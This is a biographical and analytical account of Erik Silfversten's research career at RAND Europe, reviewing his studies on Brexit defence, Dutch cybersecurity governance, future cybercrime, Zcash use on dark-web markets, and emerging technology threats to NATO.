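# Erik Silfversten: a career in cyber, security and foresight research at RAND Europe

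## Education, early cybersecurity work and first years at RAND Europe

Erik Silfversten researches cybersecurity, defence and emerging technology at RAND Europe, where he is deputy director of the Defence, Security and Justice research group and leads the Centre for Futures and Foresight Studies. RAND Europe is the European arm of RAND, a not-for-profit policy research institute that does much of its work for governments and international bodies. In this field, emerging technologies are those still developing or spreading whose effects on security remain uncertain, such as AI or connected household devices.

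Little public information is available about Silfversten's early career. *Erik Silfversten*, a profile published by the Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) at the University of Cambridge, lists his present post. An older CSaP profile, written when he was an analyst, is the main source for the period before he joined RAND Europe. It is a short biography of the kind people usually supply about themselves, and it gives no dates.

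Silfversten graduated summa cum laude from the University of Nottingham with an M.Sci. (Hons) in international relations and global issues. In Britain, an M.Sci. is normally an undergraduate degree with a master's year built in. International relations is the study of how states deal with each other through diplomacy, trade, law and force, and of problems that no state can solve alone. Students learn to analyse political decisions and weigh the evidence about them, but they don't usually learn how computer networks work.

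His other qualification, Certified Ethical Hacker, partly fills that gap. It is a professional certificate in attackers' techniques, such as scanning a network for weak points, cracking passwords or exploiting faults in a web application. An ethical hacker uses these techniques with the owner's permission and reports the weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. The certificate does not show that its holder has tested systems for a living. It is probably useful to him as a government adviser because it helps him understand what engineers tell him.

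### IMPACT and national cybersecurity

Before joining RAND Europe, Silfversten was manager for policy and strategic development at the International Multilateral Partnership Against Cyber Threats (IMPACT), a cybersecurity partner of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Mark Sharron, in a glossary entry for the company ISMS.online, describes IMPACT as a cybersecurity alliance with United Nations backing, dating from 2008. It is unknown how long Silfversten stayed there.

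CSaP credits him with wide experience of helping governments with national cybersecurity strategies, computer incident response teams, threat intelligence and information sharing, international cooperation, and the evaluation of cyber capabilities. The profile lists this work straight after his IMPACT post without linking the two, and some of it may date from his time at RAND Europe.

A computer incident response team is the group a country or organisation calls on during an attack. It works out what happened, helps contain the damage and warns others who may be next. Those warnings draw on threat intelligence, which is knowledge of who is attacking and how. This knowledge is much more useful if the first victim shares it quickly.

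The organisers of ITU's *Cybersecurity Workshop*, held in Geneva in April 2016, observed that some countries had set up response teams, begun awareness campaigns and written plans to protect critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as energy, water and telecommunications whose failure would seriously disrupt society. They considered these steps vital but tactical, and said a national strategy had to combine them into one approach for the whole country. They added that a strategy is useful only once a government turns it into a plan of action and keeps adjusting that plan. ITU (2016) counted public national cybersecurity strategies in only 73 of its 193 member states in November 2016.

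Evaluating cyber capabilities means testing whether they would work under pressure. One way to do this is a national cyberdrill, in which organisers invent a realistic political crisis, simulate the accompanying attacks, and watch how each participant responds in its own role. In a table-top exercise, participants discuss an invented scenario and choose their responses without touching live systems. In a job advert for wargaming specialists, RAND Europe lists table-top exercises as a type of analytical game.

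Silfversten had joined RAND Europe by 19 April 2016, when he presented *Research conducted in Cybersecurity Strategies* (2016) on the second day of the Geneva workshop, in a session on implementing national strategies. The ITU listed him under RAND Europe's name, which is the earliest dated evidence of him there. None of his public biographies gives a joining date or explains how he was hired. The most junior post they record for him there is analyst, though he may have started in a lower one. The newer CSaP profile refers to more than a decade of work for governments, international organisations and industry, but that could include his years at IMPACT.

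### How RAND Europe works

Silfversten's new employer, RAND Europe, says in *Research Analyst*, an undated job advert, that it combines the rigour of a university with the task-oriented approach of a consultancy. Much of its output is commissioned studies, which outside clients define and pay for and which RAND Europe usually publishes. Staff read invitations to tender, choose the ones that suit them, and write proposals. The institute works for governments, foundations, charities, universities and companies from offices in Cambridge, Brussels and The Hague. According to a recruitment notice from RAND Europe (2026), it has about 200 staff and more than 200 projects a year.

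Its methods range from large-scale data analysis to scenario planning, gaming and foresight. Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to improve present decisions rather than predict one outcome. It often uses horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later.

RAND relies on commissions, and a client who pays for one study may also pay for the next, which could threaten its independence. It addresses this risk through review and disclosure. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) is the latest version of rules that go back to 1997, and Silfversten began under the 2009 edition. The current version has six headings (engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigour, transparency and legitimacy) and comes with guidance for applying them when a project starts, while it is running and when reviewers read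 the finished product. In *Research Integrity*, RAND also commits to publishing findings openly, naming the funders of published research and requiring staff to disclose conflicts of interest.

These safeguards let a reader see who paid for a published study, but they help less with the work that RAND Europe does not publish. RAND Europe's *Senior Research Analyst / Research Leader* (2026), an advert for a defence post in The Hague, mentions both classified and unclassified research. A list of Silfversten's publications may therefore not cover all his work.

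The same adverts give a fair idea of the career ladder, although they date from well after he held junior posts. RAND Europe's research staff includes research assistants, junior analysts, analysts, senior analysts and research leaders. Under the guidance of an experienced project leader, an analyst carries out research, drafts reports, keeps in daily contact with the client and may manage a project's budget and timetable. Analysts also prepare small proposals. The undated analyst advert offers a starting salary of £30,000.

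Research leaders carry out research and have to bring in work. The Cambridge post advertised in 2026, at £53,000 or more, involves designing and directing studies, leading bids, mentoring colleagues and contributing to the group's revenue targets. Senior analysts come between the two grades. In The Hague, RAND Europe advertised the senior analyst and research leader grades together, with one list of duties and starting salaries of €47,000 and €60,000, so the difference between them seems to depend partly on experience.

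Assistant directors and deputy directors help manage a research group under its director. UK Parliament's *RAND Europe*, a record of positions held at the organisation, lists both titles, mostly in defence and security. No public job description explains how their duties differ. According to RAND Europe's *Defence, Security and Justice*, Silfversten's group covers defence strategy, equipment, personnel policy, technology trends and the resilience of societies.

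### The 2017 Brexit study

The largest published study from his early years there is *Defence and security after Brexit* (2017), which he wrote with James Black, Alex Hall, Kate Cox and Marta Kepe. It came out in three parts: a long compendium, a shorter overview and a collection of international perspectives. Britain had voted on 23 June 2016 to leave the European Union, and the government had made few contingency plans, partly because it feared a leak would influence the vote. The study examined what leaving might mean for defence and security in Britain, in Europe and beyond, what policymakers could do about it in the short term, and which questions most needed research.

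RAND paid for this study from the independent research provisions in its contracts to run research centres for the US Department of Defense. No outside client commissioned it or set its question.

The team began by listing what Britain did, and had promised to do, as a defence and security power. For each area, it then wrote hypotheses about plausible outcomes and tested them in 42 interviews with experts from Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States. At a workshop, 11 outside experts discussed the international roles of Britain and the EU, the capabilities behind those roles, and counterterrorism and information sharing. The work ran from July to October 2016. Black and colleagues acknowledged that their experts might have personal and institutional biases, and that they had worked quickly with limited resources. They finished the analysis before Donald Trump won the American presidency,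 which added uncertainties they had not examined.

They tried to map the range of plausible outcomes rather than predict one, so the study was in effect foresight research. Their main conclusion was that leaving the EU would cause more immediate practical trouble for security than for defence. National governments still largely controlled defence, and Britain's most important military ties were through NATO and agreements with single countries. Policing and counterterrorism relied much more on EU systems. British authorities searched the databases of Europol, the EU's police agency, about 250,000 times a year, and experts worried about losing this access and the European Arrest Warrant, which speeds up the handover of suspects between countries. Many of the people consulted thought security cooperation was "too big to fail" and expected Britain and the EU to find some arrangement.

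The authors saw a chance for the EU to integrate further on defence without the British veto. They doubted that the veto had been the only obstacle, since the remaining members disagreed about threats, money and the use of force. Renewed calls for Scottish independence raised a separate difficulty, because Britain bases its nuclear-armed submarines in Scotland. Many of the experts thought independence unlikely, but its effects would have been profound.

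The compendium of *Defence and security after Brexit* (2017) has a section of about five pages on cybersecurity, Silfversten's own subject. It opens with the observation that hardly anyone had discussed cybersecurity during the referendum campaign, and that it was not a focus of the literature or the interviews. The section offers several explanations. Response teams in different countries had learned to share information directly, without waiting for a treaty, and such habits might survive a change in institutions. Most of Britain's new spending, £1.9 billion over five years (£1.6 billion in the overview), was also going to national bodies and capabilities outside the EU's reach, including a new National Cyber Security Centre. There were also precedents for cooperation from outside the EU, since Norway took part in EU research and planned to adopt the main EU rules, and Switzerland belonged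 to a group of European government response teams.

The concerns their sources did express fell into four areas. One was data protection. British companies that operated in the EU or sold to its citizens would still have to meet the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's new privacy law, so the authors expected Britain to bring its Data Protection Act of 1998 into line. Parliament replaced that act in 2018. A second concern was influence, because Britain would still be subject to many of these rules but would no longer help to write them. The EU might also give privacy more weight against intelligence-gathering once Britain had no say in its decisions.

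Several interviewees brought up critical infrastructure. The EU's directive on the security of network and information systems would no longer apply automatically in Britain, but British and continental infrastructure would remain interlinked, so having two sets of rules could create new weaknesses. Black and colleagues saw a further risk in relying on NATO instead, since a military alliance might shift attention from civilian systems to cyber defence. They also discussed foreign technology in national infrastructure, using Chinese involvement in the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant as an example, and whether Britain, while seeking new trade deals, would accept security risks it might otherwise refuse.

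The last concern was that ending free movement from the EU could worsen the industry's shortage of qualified staff unless the government negotiated a faster route for specialists.

The evidence for all this is slight, and the authors were fairly open about that. They could not tell whether experts were silent on cybersecurity because they expected little change or because they had overlooked it. The section is best read as a list of issues to investigate. Its firmest conclusion is that most of the outcome would depend on the wider deal over the single market and free movement.

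The study does not attribute those pages to Silfversten, and no chapter is credited to a single author. Its five authors take joint responsibility for any errors. Silfversten is listed last, but the last three names are in alphabetical order, so his position does not indicate what he contributed. The authors thank three reviewers, Hans Pung, Dan Jenkins and Michael McNerney, all from RAND.

Hall and Black (2017), in *How Will Defence and Security Be Affected by Brexit?*, summarised the study for *Prospect* magazine that March and argued that Britain and the EU depended on each other too much to let security cooperation lapse. Silfversten was not a named author of the piece. His HuffPost UK contributor page, *Erik Silfversten*, describes him as an analyst working on cybersecurity and the implications of emerging technologies, but it lists no articles. No signed commentary by him from before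 2019 has been found.

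## Reviewing Dutch cybersecurity policy, 2019 to 2020

In 2019 and 2020 Silfversten was first author of a two-part review of cybersecurity for the Dutch government. The WODC, the research centre of the Ministry of Justice and Security, commissioned it for the National Coordinator for Security and Counterterrorism (NCTV), which is under the same ministry. The NCTV was preparing a research agenda and wanted to find gaps in its own knowledge and in that of academics. Parallel reviews covered counterterrorism and crisis management.

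Silfversten wrote the first report with Erik Frinking, Nathan Ryan and Marina Favaro, and the second with Victoria Jordan, Kevin Martin, Diana Dascalu and Frinking. Both prefaces list Silfversten as the contact, but neither names a project leader. He is listed first on both reports, and neither list is alphabetical, which suggests that he led the work or did much of it. In the same years he also worked on studies of cybercrime, the cryptocurrency Zcash and NATO.

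### From 60 issues to four themes

The first phase was a quick survey of the whole field. In *Cybersecurity*, Silfversten, Frinking and colleagues (2019) searched the literature and interviewed experts to find problems that people considered prominent and subjects that researchers had neglected. They found 60 and merged similar ones into 11 topics. Their executive summary does not give the number of documents or interviews they used.

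Dutch experts then assessed the 11 topics at a workshop. They considered how prominent each one was, how well people understood it, how relevant it was to the NCTV and how urgently it needed action. Four themes came out on top:

- cybersecurity governance, meaning how government and others divide and coordinate the work of protecting the country
- trust in information and data, including the algorithms that increasingly analyse them
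- the security of critical infrastructure
- supply chain security, which concerns weaknesses in the technology and services that organisations buy from others

Cybercrime, human error and the economics of cybersecurity were among the topics that dropped out. Relevance to the NCTV was one of the criteria, so the final list sets priorities for one client and does not rank the gravest threats. It also relies on the experts' perceptions. Silfversten and colleagues found few reliable datasets, especially large ones covering many years, so policymakers had little way to tell whether earlier decisions had worked. Nor could the researchers establish from the experts or the literature how much risk the Netherlands ran by depending on foreign technology.

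The team expected its proposed research questions to stay useful for about two years. It also warned the NCTV that more research would not always help, because officials sometimes know what to do but lack the money, the political will or the practical means to do it.

### Nine questions for the second phase

The NCTV chose governance and critical infrastructure for closer study. *Cybersecurity* (Silfversten, Jordan and colleagues, 2020), published that December, answered nine questions. Five were about governance: how to improve the Dutch model, how to arrange responsibility for the system as a whole, what the Netherlands could learn from other countries, how to manage skills, and how to measure whether policy works. The other four were about critical infrastructure: what risks arise from combining old and new technology, how to measure the maturity of its security, how to protect industrial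 control systems, and how to prevent damage by hostile groups.

Seven of the nine questions had appeared in similar form in the first report. The questions about overall responsibility and hostile groups were new. They probably came from the NCTV, which helped set the questions and was increasingly interested in how attackers behave.

The team reviewed literature, interviewed Dutch and foreign experts by telephone, and profiled the systems in Estonia, Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The highest interview number cited in the footnotes is 17. At workshops on 7 and 8 September 2020, Dutch experts discussed and challenged the emerging findings. A steering committee of three academics, one ministry official and one member of the WODC commented on the work, so the client had some say in it. James Black, who had written the Brexit study with Silfversten, was one of two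 quality reviewers.

The researchers noted two limitations of their findings. The NCTV had picked subjects on which the first phase had found little good research, so solid evidence was bound to be scarce. The consultations also took place in summer, under COVID-19 restrictions, and fewer people responded than the team would have liked.

### Divided responsibilities

Dutch cybersecurity governance follows the "polder model", the national habit of deciding by consensus. Each ministry and public body looks after cybersecurity in its own area. The NCTV coordinates them but cannot give other ministries orders. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also part of the justice ministry, distributes warnings and advice.

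Some workshop participants thought that clear roles were hard to maintain across so many organisations, and that too much effort went into reacting to crises rather than preventing them, but interviewees from national government said the model worked well. Silfversten and colleagues concluded that the confusion about roles was mainly between national government and the rest of society, and less within government. This conclusion is consistent with both groups' comments, but the officials were assessing arrangements they were part of, and another interviewee suspected that ministries were reluctant to give up power.

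The NCSC also knew little about what organisations did with its advice. It had recently begun to ask central government bodies and critical infrastructure operators to follow certain recommendations or explain why they had not, but there was no clear penalty for ignoring them. One workshop participant wanted the NCSC to have enforcement powers. Two others feared that companies would then stop confiding in it, depriving it of the information it needs to warn everyone else.

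Germany and the United States also had trouble with unclear roles, while Estonia and the United Kingdom used minimum standards to bring different organisations up to a similar level. Few countries had evaluated their systems properly, so the authors could describe how each system worked but not say which worked best.

### Skills and measurement

Ministries also managed their cybersecurity workforces separately, and nobody had a full picture of the skills the government had or needed. The government had no agreed names for cybersecurity jobs. Its personnel system listed staff under general functions, so a chief information officer might appear as a manager, and it was impossible to count the specialists. Ministries competed with each other for the same few recruits, and often with companies that paid more.

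The team suggested ways to identify missing skills, starting with a shared vocabulary, but did not try to identify them itself. Its main example was an American framework that sorts cybersecurity work into 7 categories, 33 specialty areas and 52 work roles, and lists the knowledge and abilities each role requires. With such a list, a government can compare the staff it has with the staff it needs, plan training, and show employees how they might move between posts.

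Judging whether policy works is even harder, and the report's best example comes from the United Kingdom. The country's National Cyber Security Centre runs a programme that blocks attacks and takes down malicious websites, and publishes figures on the results. The number of blocked attacks may rise because the programme is catching more of them or because there are more attacks, and it may fall because attackers have given up or become better at hiding. Either trend can look like success, so the figures are of little use until someone works out what caused the change.

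Silfversten and colleagues listed eight approaches that could help, including reviews after incidents, value-for-money audits, and exercises. A table-top exercise can show whether a crisis plan would work before it is needed. They also recommended testing policies against many plausible futures, because a good policy should work in more than one of them, and foresight relies on similar thinking. However, the chapter is mostly a catalogue of methods from the literature, and the team did not try any of them on Dutch policy.

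### Old machines and uneven security

Much critical infrastructure runs on operational technology, the hardware and software that control industrial processes such as pumping water or distributing electricity. These systems last for decades, and some have had no manufacturer support for more than ten years, which means no authorised spare parts and no patches for newly discovered flaws. The systems were safer before operators connected them to office networks and the internet so that staff could monitor them remotely, because these connections give attackers a way in.

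The usual defence is to put the most important equipment behind a firewall and control who has access. One interviewee pointed out that an attacker who takes over an administrator's account may face no further barrier. Designing security into equipment from the start would be better, but it would not protect ten-year-old machinery that an operator cannot afford to replace. Another expert suggested moving old systems to low-risk parts of the network and buying new ones for the rest. The people who run industrial machinery and the people who secure computer networks train separately, and the researchers wanted each group to learn more about the other's field.

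Operators' cybersecurity varied a good deal. A few advanced sectors kept some systems on closed networks, while several infrastructure providers had such immature security that ordinary attacks were a more pressing danger than sophisticated ones by foreign states. Sectors were difficult to compare because each had its own inspectorate. Shared criteria would make comparison easier, but they would miss features particular to one sector, such as drinking water, that sector-specific criteria would capture. Experts also worried that compulsory assessments could turn into box-ticking. One recommendation was to include suppliers in any assessment, since a well-run operator may still depend on a badly run supplier.

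### The vital list and the Citrix incident

The report's first recommendation was that the NCTV should re-examine the line between critical and non-critical infrastructure. Dutch officials classify infrastructure by the damage its failure would do. Infrastructure belongs in the most critical category, which includes energy and drinking water, if its failure would cause failures in at least two other sectors and have one of three further effects: about €50 billion in economic damage; more than 10,000 people dead, seriously injured or chronically ill; or more than a million people suffering emotional harm or serious problems of survival. A lower category, which includes telecommunications and finance, starts at about a tenth of those figures.

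Operators on the list had to meet extra legal requirements and report incidents, and they received threat information from the NCSC. Organisations off the list, including those that others relied on, could miss important warnings. Each ministry decided what was critical in its own sector, largely without consulting the NCSC, and could easily overlook a service that several sectors depended on.

In December 2019 flaws became public in two networking products from the software company Citrix, which Dutch government bodies and companies used widely. The flaws let attackers run code without logging in. Citrix first offered a workaround that did not protect every system, and someone then published code showing how to exploit the flaws. The NCSC advised administrators to switch the products off until a patch was ready. Some organisations did not get the right information in time, and many business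 sectors had no response team or information-sharing network of their own.

Workshop participants discussed setting common rules for all sectors or letting companies declare themselves critical. They disagreed about whether common rules were feasible, and they feared that companies would misjudge their own importance. Silfversten and colleagues therefore asked the NCTV to explore other ways of classifying infrastructure, map the dependencies between sectors, and improve the flow of information to organisations not on the list.

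The recommendation is cautious, which is all the evidence justified. Apart from the Citrix case and a 2019 report on digital disruption by the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, most of the argument came from one workshop and one interviewee. The logic is still sound, because attacks and software flaws are not limited to what is on a ministry's list.

### Reception in the press and parliament

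Computable, a Dutch IT trade publication, made the findings sound much harsher than they were. It wrote that RAND Europe had "harsh criticism" of Dutch cybersecurity governance, which was rattling on all sides, and that the polder model worked poorly in practice. The report said that divided responsibilities "might" make roles unclear, and it noted that some officials were content with the system. Computable also wrote that the NCSC shared information about leaks and hacks only with vital organisations. In fact, the NCSC published general security advice for everyone and could pass some threat information to designated intermediaries, though non-vital organisations were likely to miss more specific warnings.

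The justice minister, Grapperhaus, sent the report to parliament on 17 December 2020 and promised a response in January (Grapperhaus, 2020, *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*). The response arrived on 3 February 2021 (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2021, *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*). He called the problems recognisable and said they made an important contribution to the further development of policy.

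He pointed to work already under way on most of the five main recommendations. The government was strengthening its protection of critical infrastructure and expanding its programme of national exercises. He agreed that minimum security requirements mattered, and a decree setting out operators' duties was at an advanced stage. He named RAND Europe when discussing the need for expertise in industrial control systems, but added that the Dutch Cyber Security Council had made the same point.

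He was also considering a change in the law to let the NCSC warn individual organisations that were not on the vital list in special cases. The change would have dealt with part of the problem exposed by Citrix, but the proposal came from a separate review of legal powers, which he had promised before the second RAND Europe report appeared. The letter shows that the minister saw the report as support for his policies, but not that the report changed them.

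Measuring results was still a problem after the agenda then in force had ended. In a letter published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2024), a later justice minister explained that evaluators could not properly judge the agenda's effects without a baseline, and that the minister had therefore asked the WODC to establish one for the strategy that replaced it. The minister credited this lesson to the evaluation, not to the RAND Europe review.

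RAND Europe has since studied, for the same two clients, whether the NCTV could measure the digital resilience of Dutch organisations. It found that there was still no coherent, standardised way to do so. Parliament received the study in January 2026 with the NCTV's *Aanbieding WODC onderzoek ‘Meetbaarheid digitale weerbaarheid van Nederlandse organisaties’* (2026). Cybersecurity remains part of the NCTV's work and, according to its *Harbersbrief* (2026), will feature in a review of national security policy due in 2027.

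## Studies of how new technologies could be misused, 2019 to 2020

Alongside the Dutch review, Silfversten worked on two commissioned studies and a book chapter about how criminals and hostile states might use new technologies. The European Commission paid for a cybercrime study to help Estonia, a cryptocurrency company paid for a study of its own product, and the chapter does not seem to have had a client. Jacopo Bellasio, then a senior analyst at RAND Europe, was first author of the cybercrime study and the chapter, and reviewed the cryptocurrency report. Marina Favaro, who had worked on the first Dutch report, co-wrote both commissioned studies.

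### Cybercrime over the next decade

The Estonian government asked the Commission to help identify which new technologies criminals might exploit, and the Commission's Structural Reform Support Service hired RAND Europe in May 2019. Bellasio, Silfversten and colleagues looked ten years ahead in *The Future of Cybercrime in Light of Technology Developments*, an overview that RAND published in December 2020. The other authors were Eireann Leverett, Anna Knack, Fiona Quimbre, Emma Louise Blondes, Favaro and Giacomo Persi Paoli.

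The team covered both cyber-enabled and cyber-dependent crime. Cyber-enabled crimes are traditional crimes, such as fraud, that the internet has changed in scale or form. Cyber-dependent crimes, such as hacking and spreading viruses, use a digital system as both the target and the means of attack.

The researchers reviewed existing knowledge and policy, scanned for relevant technologies, and asked experts and other interested parties for their views on the early findings. They then cut a long list of technologies down by considering how likely criminals were to adopt each one, how much it might change cybercrime for either side, and how much it mattered to Estonia. Seven clusters remained:

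- artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning, which could automate attacks
- autonomous devices and systems, which criminals could use to disguise their part in a crime
- computing and data storage, which could make it easier to steal and spread illicit data
- telecommunications infrastructure such as 5G, which could give criminals more speed and anonymity, and which they could also attack to cause wide disruption
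- the Internet of Things, meaning connected objects such as household appliances, which add weak points to networks and collect data worth stealing
- privacy-enhancing technologies, which can hide criminals as well as ordinary users
- blockchains and similar shared records of transactions, which criminals could manipulate or use to store illegal material that is hard to remove

The list did not include quantum computing, biotechnology, human-machine interfaces or advanced manufacturing. Experts and the literature suggested that these technologies were less relevant to cybercrime or more than ten years from maturity.

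Participants used the table-top exercise to look for policies and laws that might stop criminals from exploiting the technologies. The overview does not include the number of interviews, the make-up of the exercise or any scores for the technologies, so readers cannot tell how close the rejected ones came to being selected.

Machine learning produces programs that improve with experience, and the authors expected it to help attackers automate their work, making attacks faster, more frequent and more efficient. It could also let them tailor attacks to particular people, groups or institutions. A fraudster who writes every message by hand can send one crude message to thousands of people or a convincing one to a few, but automation makes it easier to send convincing messages to many.

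Other technologies would add to the effect. More devices would collect more data, cheaper storage would keep it, and AI would draw conclusions from it that neither people nor existing software could reach. Bellasio and colleagues expected this to produce new forms of cybercrime and more of the existing ones. They also thought AI would make attacks harder to trace, which would make cybercrime more attractive and put more strain on the police.

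Defenders could use AI to detect and prevent attacks and to recover from them more quickly. AI could also fill vacant specialist posts, or replace specialists in some areas of cybersecurity. That would matter a great deal to governments, which the Dutch review found often struggle to recruit specialists. The study does not estimate whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

They cautioned that this was not an exact prediction. Poverty, weak laws and the difficulty of prosecuting people across borders would also affect cybercrime. So would dependence on a few large technology companies, because a flaw in one popular product could affect many users at once. Many of these companies are outside the EU, which could make it harder for Estonia to investigate crimes committed through their services.

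The recommendations fell into three groups. The first was about building skills and awareness through a national awareness programme, more cybersecurity teaching in primary and secondary schools, stronger university research on emerging technologies, and possibly special training for professionals who deal with cybercrime. The second was about adapting laws and institutions. Estonia should consider whether particular technologies needed new rules, whether a national cybersecurity competence centre would be useful, and how it could do more internationally. The third was about investment. Estonia should find out what technology its police and courts needed and where spending would best improve its readiness.

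Most of this advice would hold whichever technologies turned out to matter. The team intended this, and it is reasonable when the future is so uncertain, but it also means the seven clusters had only a modest influence on the recommendations. Several of the actions amount to further study. Neither the team nor the Estonian authorities had yet analysed what the measures would cost or how to carry them out.

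### Zcash and the dark web

A cryptocurrency is digital money that usually has no central issuer and relies on cryptography to prevent counterfeiting. Bitcoin's users go by pseudonyms, but their payments are recorded publicly, and investigators can often trace where the money went. A privacy-focused cryptocurrency, or privacy coin, hides some or all of the payment details.

Zcash, launched in October 2016 and based on Bitcoin's code, lets users choose between transparent and shielded payments. A transparent payment reveals the two addresses and the amount, much as a Bitcoin payment does. A shielded payment uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that you have certain information without revealing it. The network can therefore confirm that the payment is valid without access to its details. In January 2020, only 15.5 per cent of Zcash transactions were shielded.

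Such a currency might appeal to criminals, and *Exploring the use of Zcash cryptocurrency for illicit or criminal purposes* (Silfversten, Favaro et al., 2020) looked for evidence that it did. Silfversten, by then a senior analyst, was first author and the contact for the study. The other authors were Linda Slapakova, Sascha Ishikawa, James Liu and Adrian Salas.

The team considered 226 publications and interviewed 15 experts, but the evidence was largely inconclusive. Even for Bitcoin, the best-known cryptocurrency, published estimates of the criminal share of transactions ranged from 0.5 to 44 per cent. Only about 15 per cent of the sources mentioned Zcash, and just three sources discussed its use on the dark web, which search engines do not index and people reach through software such as the Tor browser.

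The researchers therefore used RAND's Dark Web Observatory, a tool that copies listings from illegal online markets into a database. The database held 581,871 listings from eight markets, collected between October 2017 and April 2019. More than 60 per cent of the listings were for drugs, and three-quarters came from one market, Dream. The team searched the descriptions for the names and abbreviations of the main cryptocurrencies and found 64,053 matches. They took a mention as a sign that the seller accepted that currency.

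| Currency | Mentions in listings | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash | 37,757 | 59% |
| Monero, another privacy coin | 17,147 | 27% |
| Ethereum | 7,773 | 12% |
| Litecoin | 966 | 1.5% |
| Zcash | 410 | 0.6% |

The Zcash figure is 412 elsewhere in the report. The percentages are shares of mentions, and at most 11 per cent of the listings mentioned any of these currencies. Many sellers probably accepted whatever the market accepted and saw no need to say so.

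The method was also rather crude, as Silfversten and colleagues acknowledged. A search for "ETH" picked up ETH-LAD, a drug, as well as Ethereum. One of the Zcash matches was an advertisement for software that secretly mines Zcash on other people's computers. In the report's sample listing, which offers stolen hospital records, "zcash" appears in a long block of search terms, alongside the names of American states, banks and streaming services. The block ends with "skyscraper", the name of one of three sellers who posted 342 of the 412 Zcash listings. Some sellers may have mentioned Zcash only to make their listings appear in more searches within the markets, in which case even fewer sellers accepted it than the count suggests.

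Other data also suggested that Zcash was little used on the dark web. A separate database held roughly 30,000 cryptocurrency wallet addresses from the dark web, of which 42 were for Zcash, and only six of those were shielded. Leaked records from a market called Nightmare showed that Bitcoin made up 98 per cent of sales by value and Zcash 0.05 per cent. These records are better evidence than mentions in listings because they cover actual sales, though in only one market. According to The Block's *Rand Corporation report finds bitcoin is still the dark web's preferred cryptocurrency* (2020), the news site's own survey in October 2019 found that 29 of 31 markets used Bitcoin and two supported Zcash.

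Silfversten and his co-authors suggested several reasons why criminals preferred Bitcoin to Zcash. Bitcoin was easier to spend and exchange because so many people already used it, and someone demanding a ransom would want a currency the victim could get. Criminals also tended to stick to methods they knew, and some may not have understood or trusted Zcash's shielded payments. Much of this came from interviews, and the researchers called these factors speculative.

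They did find isolated cases. A hacking group called the Shadow Brokers accepted Zcash for stolen data, and an account associated with an Islamic State media group recommended it for secure purchases. American authorities sought to confiscate about 3,692 Zcash from the creator of AlphaBay, a large dark web market.

### The sponsor and the missing evidence

The Electric Coin Company, which developed and maintained Zcash, commissioned the study. In *Zcash is for economic freedom, and that's worth protecting*, the company explained that some regulators worried about criminal use of cryptocurrencies and had little good research to rely on. The study's findings could affect the company's own future, and it would have wanted the answer to be "no widespread illicit use".

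RAND named the sponsor in the preface and stated that its publications do not reflect clients' opinions, but the company supplied some of the evidence. It traced the AlphaBay founder's coins to an exchange. Silfversten and his colleagues suggested that the founder had bought them expecting the price to rise once his market announced that it would accept Zcash. This fairly innocent explanation came from an unpublished risk assessment by Zcash itself, which readers cannot check. A footnote, added at the company's request, states that the company has no special ability to trace Zcash payments. Silfversten and his colleagues also thought that the company's efforts to present Zcash as compliant with money-laundering rules might deter criminals, but they had little evidence for this.

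But the report also includes points unfavourable to its sponsor. Two interviewees thought Zcash was harder to use than its rivals, and it cites earlier research showing that careless use of shielded payments could expose other users. It also describes the search method in enough detail for others to criticise it. The main finding, that Zcash was rare on these markets, agrees with the other counts, so there is no particular reason to think the funding distorted it, though the more favourable interpretations deserve more suspicion.

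Silfversten and colleagues warned repeatedly that finding little evidence of criminal use of Zcash did not prove that such use was rare. This caution matters more for Zcash than for most currencies, since a successful shielded payment leaves researchers very little to find. Market listings are also a poor guide to money laundering, which need not involve a dark web market. The news site CryptoPotato was unimpressed by the findings and their caveats, writing "So far, so…what?" That is a bit unfair, because the data do show that sellers on the markets studied seldom advertised Zcash, though not how much criminals used it elsewhere.

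Silfversten made the same point to Forbes. The Block quoted him as saying that the team had found no significant evidence of illicit use, but that this did not mean there was none. "We have to look at technology as a neutral," he said, and then look at the actual evidence.

The listings end in April 2019, so they provide little evidence of who uses Zcash today. Its use is still hard to measure. TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, notes on its product page *Zcash (ZEC)* that shielded transfers hide their details.

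### NATO and emerging technologies

Bellasio and Silfversten also wrote a chapter for *Cyber Threats and NATO 2030*, a book edited by Ertan, Floyd and colleagues (2020). Its publisher was the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn, a research and training centre accredited by NATO but outside its command structure. The editors meant the book to contribute to a discussion about NATO's next decade that its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, had opened that June.

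The chapter appears to be the authors' own contribution, made with some help from their employer, and there is no sign that NATO commissioned it. It names no client, a disclaimer attributes the views to the authors, and they thank two RAND Europe colleagues for their support. At least two outside experts reviewed each chapter without knowing who had written it.

Bellasio and Silfversten drew on a database of more than 3,000 scientific and technological developments that RAND Europe's Centre for Futures and Foresight Studies had collected from English, Russian and Mandarin sources. Silfversten was by then the centre's co-director. The two researchers chose six areas that seemed likely to advance in the next decade and affect cyber threats: AI, autonomous systems, computing and telecommunications, space technology, human-machine interfaces and quantum computing.

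The cybercrime study had left out human-machine interfaces and quantum computing, which armed forces have more reason to worry about. An attacker who tampers with the information an interface gives a pilot could cause a fatal mistake, and advances in quantum technology could defeat the encryption that protects NATO's communications. The two authors admitted that the timing of quantum advances was very hard to predict.

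They discussed three main dangers from AI. The first was automated attacks. They wrote that nobody had yet observed these "in the wild", but companies were already selling automated services that probe a client's network for weaknesses and identify the targets most attractive to an attacker, using methods that a real attacker could also use.

The second was adversarial AI, in which an opponent makes a machine-learning system behave as the opponent wants. This is especially dangerous if the system acts without human supervision, or if commanders rely on it to understand a battle. According to the study, people who assessed the security of such systems lacked a common language for describing the systems' weaknesses.

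The third was deception. Deepfakes, synthetic recordings that imitate real people, could make politicians or commanders appear to say things they never said, and software could already produce them live during a video call. AI-run social media accounts were becoming harder to distinguish from human ones. Hostile states might use both to set NATO members against each other, or to turn local people against NATO forces. If such fakes became common enough, the public might lose trust in information and institutions generally.

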